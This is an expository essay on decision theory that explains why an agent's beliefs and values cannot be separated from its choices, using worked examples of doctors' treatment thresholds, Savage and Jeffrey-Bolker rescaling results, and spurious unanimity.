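# Telling differences in belief from differences in values when agents choose differently

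## How beliefs and values combine in a choice

Decision theory explains an agent's choices by what the agent believes about the world and what it values. Two agents who face the same options can therefore choose differently because of a difference in either, and someone who sees only their choices often cannot tell which. Economists face this problem when they infer preferences from purchases, as do artificial intelligence researchers when they build programs that learn people's goals from their behaviour or when they judge a language model's values by its answers.

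The American philosopher Charles Stevenson organised his ethical theory around the same distinction. In *Ethics and Language* (1944) he separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, where an attitude is a desire or any other state of being for or against something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of two medical researchers who disagree about a funding decision. They may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a proposed treatment would cure it, or they may agree about what each of two treatments would do but disagree about which disease deserves the limited money. Stevenson also described an onlooker who sees a chess expert open weakly against a novice. The expert could make the same move because they think it is strong, or out of charity, knowing that it is weak.

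### The parts of a decision

The usual vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A *state* is a way the world may be, outside the agent's control and often unknown to them. An *action* is something the agent can do, and an *outcome* is what follows from an action in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that this scheme separates belief from desire, since agents have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes.

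A *belief*, or credence, is the probability that an agent gives to a state or to an effect of an action. A *utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the agent, and an agent's values are the whole set of these numbers. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

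In the standard theory a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

A choice can depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So two people can rank every outcome identically and still choose differently because their values differ.

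The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of the agent's choices, so nobody can say that 5 units for one person equal 5 units for another. But these changes do not affect the ratio between two gaps on one person's scale, so these ratios can be compared across people.

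When an agent acts in many situations, its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each one, so a single choice reveals only one part of the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, values take the form of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action.

### The doctor's rule

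Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill, and no further test is available. There are two states and two actions, hence four outcomes. Write *p* for the probability the doctor gives to illness. Treatment is better than no treatment if

*p* × U(treated, ill) + (1 − *p*) × U(treated, well) > *p* × U(untreated, ill) + (1 − *p*) × U(untreated, well)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, simplify this comparison with two differences, following the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The benefit *B* is what treatment adds when the patient is ill: U(treated, ill) − U(untreated, ill). The harm *C* is what treatment costs when the patient is well: U(untreated, well) − U(treated, well). Collecting terms, the doctor treats when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or, after dividing both sides by the right-hand side, when

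*p*/(1 − *p*) × *B*/*C* > 1

The doctor's choice depends only on the product of two factors. The first is the odds of illness, which are 2 to 8, or 0.25, when the probability is 0.2. The second is the *stake ratio*, the benefit of treating an ill patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. The odds reflect all the doctor's relevant beliefs, and the stake ratio reflects all the relevant values. Doubling the odds therefore moves the doctor as far towards treatment as doubling the stake ratio does.

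Clinicians more often state the rule as a treatment threshold, *C*/(*B* + *C*), the probability above which treatment is worthwhile. Mandell, in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, gives the example of a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected heart attack. For illustration, the drug might lower mortality by 3 percentage points among patients who are having a heart attack and kill 1% of those who are not, through bleeding in the skull. If only short-term deaths count, the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), so the doctor should give the drug when the probability of a heart attack exceeds 25%. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the method to cases where a test is available, deriving one threshold for ordering the test and another for treating without it.

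The rule assumes that the utility of an outcome stays the same whatever the probability of illness. Djulbegovic, Hozo and their co-authors observe that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The clot then counts twice, once in the probability and once in the utility, so the two factors are no longer cleanly separate.

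Doctors follow the rule only roughly. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia to 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians. As the rule predicts, fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. Yet a model that mixes calculation with anticipated regret matched the individual decisions better than expected utility did, even though the researchers had told participants the expected-utility threshold. The survey was small and the patients were hypothetical, but the results are reason enough to treat the rule as an idealisation.

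### Three doctors

Now take three doctors who follow the rule exactly and consider the same patient.

| | Probability of illness | Odds | Stake ratio | Product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | treats |
| Doctor B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | does not treat |
| Doctor C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | does not treat |

Doctor B has the same values as Doctor A but thinks illness is less likely. Doctor C agrees with Doctor A's estimate but cares more about the harm of needless treatment relative to the benefit of needed treatment. Doctors A and B would each treat any patient they thought had more than a one-third chance of being ill, while Doctor C would treat only above two thirds. For this patient, Doctors B and C make the same choice and have the same product.

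Doctors A and C can choose differently because of their values even if they rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose all three doctors assign a utility of 10 to leaving a healthy patient untreated and 2 to leaving an ill patient untreated. Doctors A and B assign 8 to treating a healthy patient and 6 to treating an ill one, so the benefit of treatment is 4 and the harm is 2. Doctor C assigns 6 and 4 to the same two outcomes, so the benefit is 2 and the harm is 4. If the patient is equally likely to be healthy or ill, treatment has an expected utility of 7 for Doctor A and 5 for Doctor C, while leaving the patient untreated has an expected utility of 6 for both. Doctor A would therefore treat the patient and Doctor C would not. A questionnaire that asked the doctors only to rank the four outcomes would not reveal this difference in values, because all three would give the same ranking.

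### Why the source of a difference matters

The most practical consequence is that sharing evidence can persuade only those who have not already taken it into account. Evidence multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. Suppose all three doctors began with a probability of 0.2, and Doctors A and C, but not Doctor B, then saw a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raised their odds from 0.25 to 1. Once Doctor A passes the result on, Doctor B's product rises from 0.5 to 2 and Doctor B treats. Passing it to Doctor C changes nothing, because Doctor C has already counted it. More generally, according to an Oxford University Press summary of Stevenson, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, but a conflict of attitudes may remain even after complete agreement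 on the facts.

Doctor C still responds to evidence. A test result that none of the three has seen, with any likelihood ratio above 2, raises the products of both Doctor B and Doctor C above 1. Doctor C's disagreement with Doctor A was not about the facts, even though such a result would change Doctor C's choice. Doctors B and C differ in how they respond to evidence that Doctor A already has.

Doctors B and C agree about the first patient, but that doesn't predict whether they will agree in other cases. If both thought a patient was as likely to be ill as not, Doctor B would treat and Doctor C would not. If the original patient could be given a drug without the side effect that concerns Doctor C, both doctors would have a stake ratio of 2, and Doctor C would treat while Doctor B would still refuse.

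Practising doctors differ in both beliefs and values, and these differences affect which remedy works. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, studied Danish general practitioners who had to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for suspected urinary tract infections before laboratory results came back. They found that the doctors varied widely in how well they diagnosed bacterial infections, and that over a third made no use of the information about a patient's type in administrative records. The doctors also differed in how they weighed the social cost of antibiotic resistance. On average, they set the cost of one prescription at 0.56 of the benefit of curing one patient, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across doctors.

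Ribers and Ullrich then simulated two policies. The first gave every doctor a machine-learning prediction of whether the patient had a bacterial infection, which affects doctors' beliefs. The second made doctors put more weight on antibiotic resistance, as a tax or a nudge might, which affects their values. Ribers and Ullrich set the strength of the second policy so that both cut total prescribing by 25.4%, but the two groups of patients who lost their prescriptions were not the same.

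| Simulated change | Better information | More weight on resistance |
|---|---|---|
| All prescriptions | −25.4% | −25.4% |
| Prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection | −44.4% | −33.4% |
| Bacterial infections treated | −13.2% | −20.0% |

These figures come from an estimated model of the doctors, not from a trial, so any errors in the model affect them too. Still, a health authority that looked only at the number of prescriptions would consider the two policies equally successful, even though one left many more infections untreated.

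### The identification question

An observer who knows the doctors' odds and stake ratios can tell at once whether they differ in belief, in values, or in both. It is harder to start from what two agents do and work out which differences in belief and values are compatible with it.

Take an observer who sees Doctor A treat and Doctor B withhold treatment, and who knows that both follow the rule. The observer learns that Doctor A's product is above 1 and that Doctor B's is not. It follows that

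(odds of A / odds of B) × (stake ratio of A / stake ratio of B) > 1

The first factor is actually 4 and the second is 1, but the observer cannot see this. The inequality also holds if the first factor is 1 and the second is 4, in which case the doctors agree about the patient and differ only in values. It holds even if the first is 1/4 and the second is 16, so the doctor who treats may think illness is less likely than the other doctor does. The observer can rule out only the case where Doctor A has neither higher odds nor a higher stake ratio than Doctor B.

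Matching choices reveal even less. When Doctors B and C both withhold treatment, each doctor's product is at most 1, but their beliefs and values could each differ by any amount or not at all. Two doctors who both treat may likewise agree only because their differences in belief and values offset each other.

Economists call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. They call two explanations *observationally equivalent* if both predict exactly the same data. Observing more choices narrows the possible combinations of beliefs and values, but not always to one, because under some conditions an observer can rescale probabilities and utilities against each other without changing any predicted choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers therefore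 commonly assume what people's expectations are.

Researchers' assumptions can determine their findings. Ribers and Ullrich point to two earlier studies that made opposite assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied judges' bail decisions, assumed that all judges were equally good at predicting risk and attributed the variation in their decisions to differences in leniency, a preference. Currie and MacLeod, who studied caesarean sections, allowed doctors to differ in skill but assumed they had the same preferences. Ribers and Ullrich could let both skill and preferences vary because laboratory results, which arrived days after the prescribing decision, showed which patients had a bacterial infection, including those the doctor had not treated.

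## Exchanging probability for utility without changing any choice

Often an observer cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values, however many choices they see, even if the agent is perfectly rational. For any belief that gives every state a probability above zero, some set of utilities will make that belief fit everything the agent would choose.

### The rescaling result

Write μ(*s*) for the probability that an agent gives to state *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) for the utility of getting *x* in that state. An action *f* yields *f*(*s*) in state *s*, so its expected utility is

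EU(*f*) = Σ μ(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*), *s*)

Now choose any other belief μ′ that gives every state a probability above zero, a condition that mathematicians call full support. Define new utilities by

*u*′(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*) × μ(*s*)/μ′(*s*)

Each term of the new expected utility is μ′(*s*) × *u*′(*f*(*s*), *s*). The μ′(*s*) in front cancels the μ′(*s*) in the denominator of *u*′, which leaves the old term, μ(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*), *s*). Every action therefore has the same expected utility as before, so an agent with μ′ and *u*′ makes the same choices as an agent with μ and *u*. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the result for two states and points out that it holds even if the observer knows the agent's ranking of all possible actions.

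Doctor A gives illness a probability of 0.5 and has a stake ratio of 2. We can lower the probability to 0.2 without changing any choice by multiplying the utilities in the "ill" state by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and those in the "well" state by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. We will call the doctor with these new numbers Doctor D.

| | Doctor A | Doctor D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of illness | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| U(treated, ill) | 6 | 15 |
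| U(untreated, ill) | 2 | 5 |
| U(treated, well) | 8 | 5 |
| U(untreated, well) | 10 | 6.25 |
| Stake ratio | 4/2 = 2 | 10/1.25 = 8 |
| Expected utility of treating | 7 | 7 |
| Expected utility of not treating | 6 | 6 |

Doctor D's odds are a quarter of Doctor A's, but Doctor D's stake ratio is four times as large, so odds times stake ratio is 2 for both and both treat. Offering them more options would not help an observer tell the doctors apart. For example, if Doctor A assigns a half dose a utility of 5 for an ill patient and 9.5 for a healthy one, the half dose has an expected utility of 7.25. Rescaling gives Doctor D utilities of 12.5 and 5.9375, which also give an expected utility of 7.25.

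Doctor D's utilities rank a treated ill patient above a healthy one, which looks odd. But the doctor cannot choose whether the patient is ill, so subtracting 11 from both "ill" utilities lowers the expected utility of every action by 2.2 and changes no choices. The utilities become 4, −6, 5 and 6.25, which rank the outcomes in the same order as Doctor A's. An observer who found Doctor D's values implausible would need to object to the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

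### Watching the agent learn

Even though beliefs change with evidence and values usually do not, an observer cannot tell them apart by watching the doctors' choices as they learn, provided the doctors agree on the strength of the evidence. Suppose both see a new test result and agree on its likelihood ratio, *L*. Doctor A's product becomes 1 × *L* × 2 and Doctor D's becomes 0.25 × *L* × 8, and both equal 2*L*. If the result points towards health, with *L* = 0.4, Doctor A's probability of illness falls to about 0.29 and Doctor D's to about 0.09. Both products are then 0.8, so both doctors stop treating at the same moment.

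This holds for any number of states. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state *s* after evidence *e* is μ(*s*) × P(*e* | *s*)/μ(*e*), where μ(*e*) is how probable the agent thought the evidence was overall. Putting this into the expected utilities gives

μ′(*s* | *e*) × *u*′(*x*, *s*) = μ(*s* | *e*) × *u*(*x*, *s*) × μ(*e*)/μ′(*e*)

The last factor is the same positive number for every state and every action, so multiplying by it doesn't change the order of the expected utilities.

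By watching an agent learn, an observer can find out how strong the agent takes a piece of evidence to be, but not the odds from which the agent started. For example, if a test result makes Doctor A act as though the product had fallen from 2 to 0.8, and the doctor's utilities have stayed the same, the observer can infer a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Evidence separates Doctors B and C only if one has already counted it and the other has not, so to use that difference, an observer must know what each doctor has already seen.

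The argument assumes that the agent cannot influence which state occurs. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) describes an insurance case where this assumption fails, because clients can take more or less care to avoid a loss. An insurer may describe a client's present preferences correctly but be wrong about the client's probabilities. When new information calls for a revised policy, the insurer may mispredict the client's new preferences and offer terms that the client will accept but that no longer give them a reason to take care.

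### Agreement on one decision

A change in probability can have the same effect on one decision as a change in utility without having the same effect on every decision. The essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn, who want their donations to do the most good. Both used to fund malaria prevention. They thought research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. By their estimate, funding it was worth 100,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the same money could save by preventing malaria.

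Both then switched to alignment research. April had come to believe the research had a 10% chance of working. Autumn still put the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about future generations had persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now values the research at 1 billion lives in expectation, so they make the same funding decision, although April changed a belief and Autumn changed a value.

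Autumn's probability of success is 10,000 times smaller than April's and the value she places on success is 10,000 times larger, as the formula requires. But the formula applies to every option, including malaria nets. To match April in all possible choices, Autumn would have to count each life saved by a net as 10,000 lives if alignment research would work, and as about 0.9 of a life if it would not. Nobody would attribute such values to her. On more ordinary assumptions, the two donors agree about this grant but could disagree about others.

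New evidence can also separate them, as a comment under the essay shows with a similar pair. A founder who gives a company a 10% chance of making $9 billion has the same expected profit as one who gives it a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Suppose they then see evidence that is twice as probable if the company will succeed as if it will fail. Their probabilities rise to about 18% and 95%, and their expected profits become about $1.64 billion and $0.95 billion. The second founder would need a probability of 164% to match the first's expected profit. The two can now choose differently because they assign different payoffs to the company's success but the same values to the alternatives to founding it. If the second founder's utilities for those alternatives were rescaled as well, the two would keep making the same choices.

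Professional traders make the full exchange on purpose. Suppose a trader thinks a crash and a boom are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much in a crash. The trader can price a financial product by treating a dollar as equally valuable in both states and giving the crash a probability of 2/3. As the essay explains, traders often use these "risk-neutral" probabilities because they make the mathematics easier. Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that the trader was a pessimist. Similarly, someone who saw Bart, the essay's example of an ordinary investor, buy bonds might not know whether he did so because losing his retirement savings would hurt him badly or because he grew up during a financial crash and overestimates the risk of another.

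### How Savage obtained a single probability

The exchange gave Autumn strange values for malaria nets, but it is no longer available if a life saved must count the same whether or not alignment research would work. Savage's theory generalizes this requirement by representing the agent with a *state-independent* utility, a function *u*(*x*) that depends on what the agent receives and not on the state. Replacing μ with μ′ would turn this into *u*(*x*) × μ(*s*)/μ′(*s*), which varies with the state unless the ratio is the same in every state. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the ratio can be the same in every state only if the two beliefs are identical. So only one probability distribution can go with a state-independent utility.

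An observer can then measure belief with bets. To find out whether someone thinks event E is more likely than event F, the observer can offer them a choice between a prize if E happens and the same prize if F happens. Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that Savage's fourth postulate requires this test to give the same answer for every pair of prizes that the agent does not find equally good.

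Choices can refute this postulate and the others, but they cannot show that the agent's real utility is state-independent. Savage's method assumes that an action that yields the same thing in every state also yields the same utility in every state. Karni describes this assumption as a convention, and the axioms do not imply it. To prove this, Karni takes any positive, bounded function γ(*s*), multiplies each state's probability by it, divides the utilities in that state by it, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences.

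The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 book. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from their correspondence. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him.

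Suppose a dollar would be worth three times as much to her if she recovers. When she bets, she then weighs recovery against continued paralysis at 0.1 × 3 to 0.9 × 1, or 1 to 3. She bets like someone who gives recovery a probability of 25% and values money equally in both states. Her bets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so an observer who applies the convention will find a state-independent utility that fits them perfectly and conclude that she gives recovery a probability of 25%. Savage accepted that the problem was serious but told Aumann, as Tsakas quotes him, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

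Calling an agent's utility state-independent therefore involves two claims. The first is that some state-independent utility fits the agent's preferences, and Tsakas notes that ordinary choices can show whether this is true. The second is that this utility is the agent's actual utility, and showing that takes further data.

The convention also depends on which prizes the observer treats as constant in utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed cases of this kind in 1990. For example, an agent might give two states a probability of 0.5 each and value every dollar equally in both. If a dollar buys 100 yen in the first state and 150 yen in the second, a yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar in the first and 1/150 in the second, so the agent weighs the two states 3 to 2 in bets paid in yen. An observer who uses dollar bets and assumes that dollars have constant utility will report a probability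 of 0.5 for the first state, while an observer who uses yen bets and makes the same assumption about yen will report 0.6. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, and each observer finds a state-independent utility that fits the bets they used.

The convention is difficult to state for the doctors. If the outcomes are "treated" and "untreated", a doctor's preference between them reverses depending on whether the patient is ill or well, so no state-independent utility fits. An observer can instead include the patient's health in the outcome, as the utilities in the table do. But Savage's theory then requires the doctor to rank an impossible action, one that yields "ill and treated" in every state, including the one in which the patient is well.

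### The version of Jeffrey and Bolker

Impossible choices of this kind are one reason some philosophers prefer a theory that Richard Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave axioms for. Preferences, probabilities and utilities in this theory all apply to propositions, such as "the patient is ill" or "I treat the patient". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

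The theory has no separate category of outcomes with fixed utilities. Broome illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on the probability of a cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on the probability of drowning. Doctor A's utility of 6 for treating an ill patient is likewise an average over full recovery, partial recovery and death, so it already depends on A's beliefs about how well the drug works. Two doctors might therefore have different stake ratios only because they disagree about the drug.

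Bolker proved that preferences in this theory do not fix a single probability and utility. If *P* and *U* represent an agent's preferences, so do

*U*′ = (*aU* + *b*)/(*cU* + *d*) and *P*′ = *P* × (*cU* + *d*)

provided that *ad* − *bc* is positive, that *cU* + *d* is positive for every proposition, and that it equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. If *c* is 0, *d* must be 1, the probabilities stay as they were, and the only freedom left is the usual choice of zero and unit for utility. Any other *c* changes the probabilities too.

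The formula is simpler if the certain proposition has a utility of 0. Then, with *a* = 1, the new probability is *P* × (1 + *cU*) and the new utility is *U*/(1 + *cU*). Suppose Doctor A has not yet decided what to do, gives treatment a probability of 0.5 and thinks treatment is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. The average of the four utilities is 6.5, so subtracting 6.5 from each gives the certain proposition a utility of 0. Let *c* be 0.1.

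| Proposition | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and treated | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.2375 | −0.53 |
| Ill and untreated | 0.25 | −4.5 | 0.1375 | −8.18 |
| Well and treated | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.2875 | 1.30 |
| Well and untreated | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.3375 | 2.59 |
| Treated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.48 |
| Untreated | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.475 | −0.53 |
| Ill | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.375 | −3.33 |

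The order of the utilities is the same in both columns, and the doctor still treats, but the probability of illness has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. The new numbers also make treatment look like evidence of illness, since the probability of illness is about 0.45 if the doctor treats and 0.29 otherwise. An observer could reject the new numbers by assuming the doctor believes that the choice has no bearing on whether the patient is ill, which in this example forces *c* to be 0. But that assumption does not follow from the doctor's preferences.

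The result is easier to see in a drawing that represents each proposition by an arrow from the origin. The horizontal coordinate of the arrow's tip is the proposition's probability, and the vertical coordinate is its probability times its utility. The arrow's slope is then the proposition's utility, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have higher slopes. Adding the arrows of two propositions that cannot both be true gives the arrow for their combination. The change in the table moves the tip of every arrow horizontally by 0.1 times its vertical coordinate. For example, "ill and untreated" moves from (0.25, −1.125) to (0.1375, −1.125). This changes the slopes but not their order, as long as every arrow still points to the right. Stretching the drawing vertically changes the unit of utility. Rotating it changes probabilities and utilities together, provided no arrow crosses the vertical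 axis.

Every arrow must keep pointing right, which limits how far the exchange can go. If no proposition is better than the best in the table or worse than the worst, *c* must lie between about −0.29 and 0.22, and the probability of illness between about 0.22 and 0.86. Doctor D's probability of 0.2 is just below this range. Jeffrey's agents rank not only actions but also news that they cannot bring about, such as the patient being ill. These extra preferences rule out some combinations of probability and utility that preferences among actions alone would allow.

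More extreme propositions narrow the range further. If utility has no upper limit, any negative *c* pushes some steep upward arrow past the vertical. If it has no lower limit, any positive *c* does the same to a steep downward arrow. So if utility is unbounded in both directions, *c* must be 0, and the preferences fix the probabilities uniquely. Broome points out that this condition is hard to recognise in practice. An agent with utility unbounded in both directions has no best or worst proposition, but neither do many agents with bounded utility, and Jeffrey's exact condition is hard to grasp intuitively.

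Savage's theory leaves less freedom to exchange probability for utility because it uses more preferences as data. Its agents rank every assignment of outcomes to states, even one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, whereas Jeffrey's agents rank only propositions about the world as they believe it to work. So an observer who wants to narrow down an agent's probabilities and utilities as far as Savage's theory allows has to ask about choices that could never arise, and assume that the answers are meaningful.

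### Whether there is a true belief to find

Some theorists do not see this as a problem. As Tsakas describes their view, a state-independent utility is a convenient normalisation, like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer. It divides preferences into probability and utility, and the division need not match anything in the agent's head, because it does not affect predictions about choices among actions. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, also start from preferences that many probability distributions fit, then offer an economic reason for selecting one as the agent's subjective probability.

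An agent can learn without a unique starting belief, which gives this position some support. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) drops Savage's fourth postulate. The preferences then no longer determine a prior probability, but Bayesian updating still works. Doctor A, for example, only needs to multiply the product of the odds and the stake ratio by the likelihood ratio, without separating the odds from the stake ratio.

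Realists about belief hold that the agent has an actual degree of confidence, which a representation can get right or wrong. Karni treats beliefs as cognitive phenomena that probabilities can measure, and Tsakas assumes that an actual belief exists even when choices do not reveal it. Tsakas argues that people want to know someone's beliefs for purposes other than predicting that person's choices. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants the expert's real forecast to guide the investor's own decisions, not to predict whether the expert would buy a house.

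If belief is only part of a representation, Doctors A and D have the same beliefs and values because they have the same preferences, and describing one as more confident of illness only reflects the observer's choice of representation. Agents with different preferences can still differ in belief, but only relative to a convention, which the observer must apply to both. A realist says instead that Doctor A thinks illness more likely than Doctor D does, even though their choices don't show it. A patient deciding whether to arrange time off work would have good reason to care which doctor was speaking.

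Even when one convention is applied to everyone, a realist cannot safely infer that people differ in belief from differences in the resulting probabilities. Tsakas discusses surveys in which Democrats and Republicans report very different probabilities for an election result, even when they are paid for accuracy. Supporters of both parties might actually give the Democrat a probability of 0.5, but value a dollar twice as much if their own side wins. Interpreting their bets by Savage's convention would then give the Democrats a probability of 2/3 for a Democratic win and the Republicans 1/3. Someone who treats belief as a representation would say that the two groups differ in belief and see no error. A realist would attribute the gap to their values. The distinction matters to a government deciding whether to regulate misinformation, because false information cannot cause a disagreement in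 belief that does not exist.

The normalising view is adequate for predicting choices when the states and outcomes stay fixed and the agent cannot influence which state occurs. Karni's insurance example shows that its predictions can fail when the agent does have such influence. The view also does not help the investor or the patient, who need a probability they can use for themselves. Realism makes sense of these needs but requires more evidence. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, sets out a general strategy for identifying beliefs when utility depends on the state, and finds that it needs preferences that go beyond choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) challenges earlier work, which had held that the problem could be solved only if the agent could influence which state occurs. Baccelli argues that a solution is possible without such influence.

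Someone who doubts that there is a true belief can cite the Jeffrey–Bolker result, which shows that even a complete ranking of propositions may not determine the division between probability and utility. A realist can answer that people also use probabilities to reason, explain what they expect and advise others, and that Doctors A and D would do all of these differently.

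## Agreement that comes from differences that cancel

Doctors A and D both treat the patient because their difference in beliefs cancels their difference in values. To find out whether they treat for the same reasons, an observer needs a case in which the differences no longer cancel. Many ordinary changes to the original case will not produce such a case.

### Breaking the agreement with a register

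Suppose a new version of the drug multiplies the harm of treating a healthy patient by the same factor, *k*, for both doctors. Both products become 2/*k*, so the doctors still agree for any *k*. They also still agree after a new test result, as long as both accept the same likelihood ratio for it.

The two doctors may choose differently once they accept the same probability of illness. Suppose the patient is drawn at random from a register in which 20% of people are ill, and both doctors take 20% as the probability that this patient is ill. Doctor D already believed this, but Doctor A's odds of illness fall from 1 to 0.25, and the doctors no longer make the same choice.

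| Change | Doctor A's product | Doctor D's product | Who treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.25 × 8 = 2 | both |
| Harm of treatment halves | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.25 × 16 = 4 | both |
| Harm of treatment triples | 1 × 0.67 = 0.67 | 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67 | neither |
| Test result with likelihood ratio 0.4 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | neither |
| Both accept the register's 20% | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 8 = 2 | only Doctor D |

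Doctor A treats when the probability of illness is above 1/3 and Doctor D when it is above 1/9, so the register must have a rate of illness between about 11% and 33% for them to choose differently. If 5% of the register were ill, neither would treat, and if half were, both would.

The test also assumes that the doctors replace their earlier probabilities with the new one. If they treated the register as one more piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, both products would fall to 0.5 and the doctors would agree again. Replacing the earlier probabilities makes sense only if the doctors know nothing else about the patient. In the history given earlier, Doctor A began with a probability of 0.2 and reached 0.5 after seeing a test result. Doctor A would therefore have already counted the 20%, so the register should change nothing. The observer would then need a different patient, about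 whom neither doctor knows anything beyond the register's figure.

The other assumption is that the register does not change the doctors' values. Doctor A's new product of 0.5 also fits a probability of 0.5 and a stake ratio of 0.5, which are Doctor C's numbers. An observer who sees only the choice has to assume that the statistic changed what Doctor A expects and not how much Doctor A minds needless treatment. That is plausible for a plain statistic, but it would be less so if the register listed frail people who tolerate the drug badly, because the harm of treatment would change along with the probability.

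### Spurious unanimity

Economists who study group decisions call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, a phrase the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin coined in a paper he wrote in 1997. He was criticizing the Pareto principle, under which a group should prefer one option to another if all its members do. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle applies in the same way whether people share their reasons for a preference or only the preference itself.

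His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome that. Everyone else there treasures the old traditions and expects only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient without disturbing those traditions. Both groups want the bridge, but the traditionalists would presumably oppose it if they came to expect the same effects as the first group.

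Mongin also gives a general recipe for such cases. Take an event *E* and two outcomes, *c* and *c*′. Option *a* yields *c* if *E* happens and *c*′ if it does not, while option *b* yields them the other way round. Then

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = [P(*E*) − P(not *E*)] × [U(*c*) − U(*c*′)]

If someone thinks *E* is more likely than not and prefers *c*, both brackets are positive. If someone thinks *E* is less likely than not and prefers *c*′, both brackets are negative. The product is positive in either case, so both people prefer option *a*, although they disagree about how likely *E* is and which outcome is better.

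Such cases are easy to find. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons, even if both are rational.

Mongin argues that a group needs reasons for its preferences, and that its members' preferring something is not itself a reason. The only reasons available are the members' own, and in cases of spurious unanimity those reasons conflict. He concludes only that the unanimity doesn't support building the bridge, not that the bridge is a bad idea.

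Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker case. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who gives himself a probability *q* of winning gets an expected utility of *q* − 5(1 − *q*) from fighting, which is above 0 only if *q* is more than 5/6, or about 83%. Both men are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight. If they had the same belief about who would win, their chances of winning would add up to 100%, and at least one would back down.

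Doctors A and D are a less extreme example. They rank the four outcomes in the same order, and both would treat at any shared probability above 1/3. But their differences still cancel here, since Doctor A would not treat if A adopted Doctor D's probability.

### Why a group cannot respect every agreement

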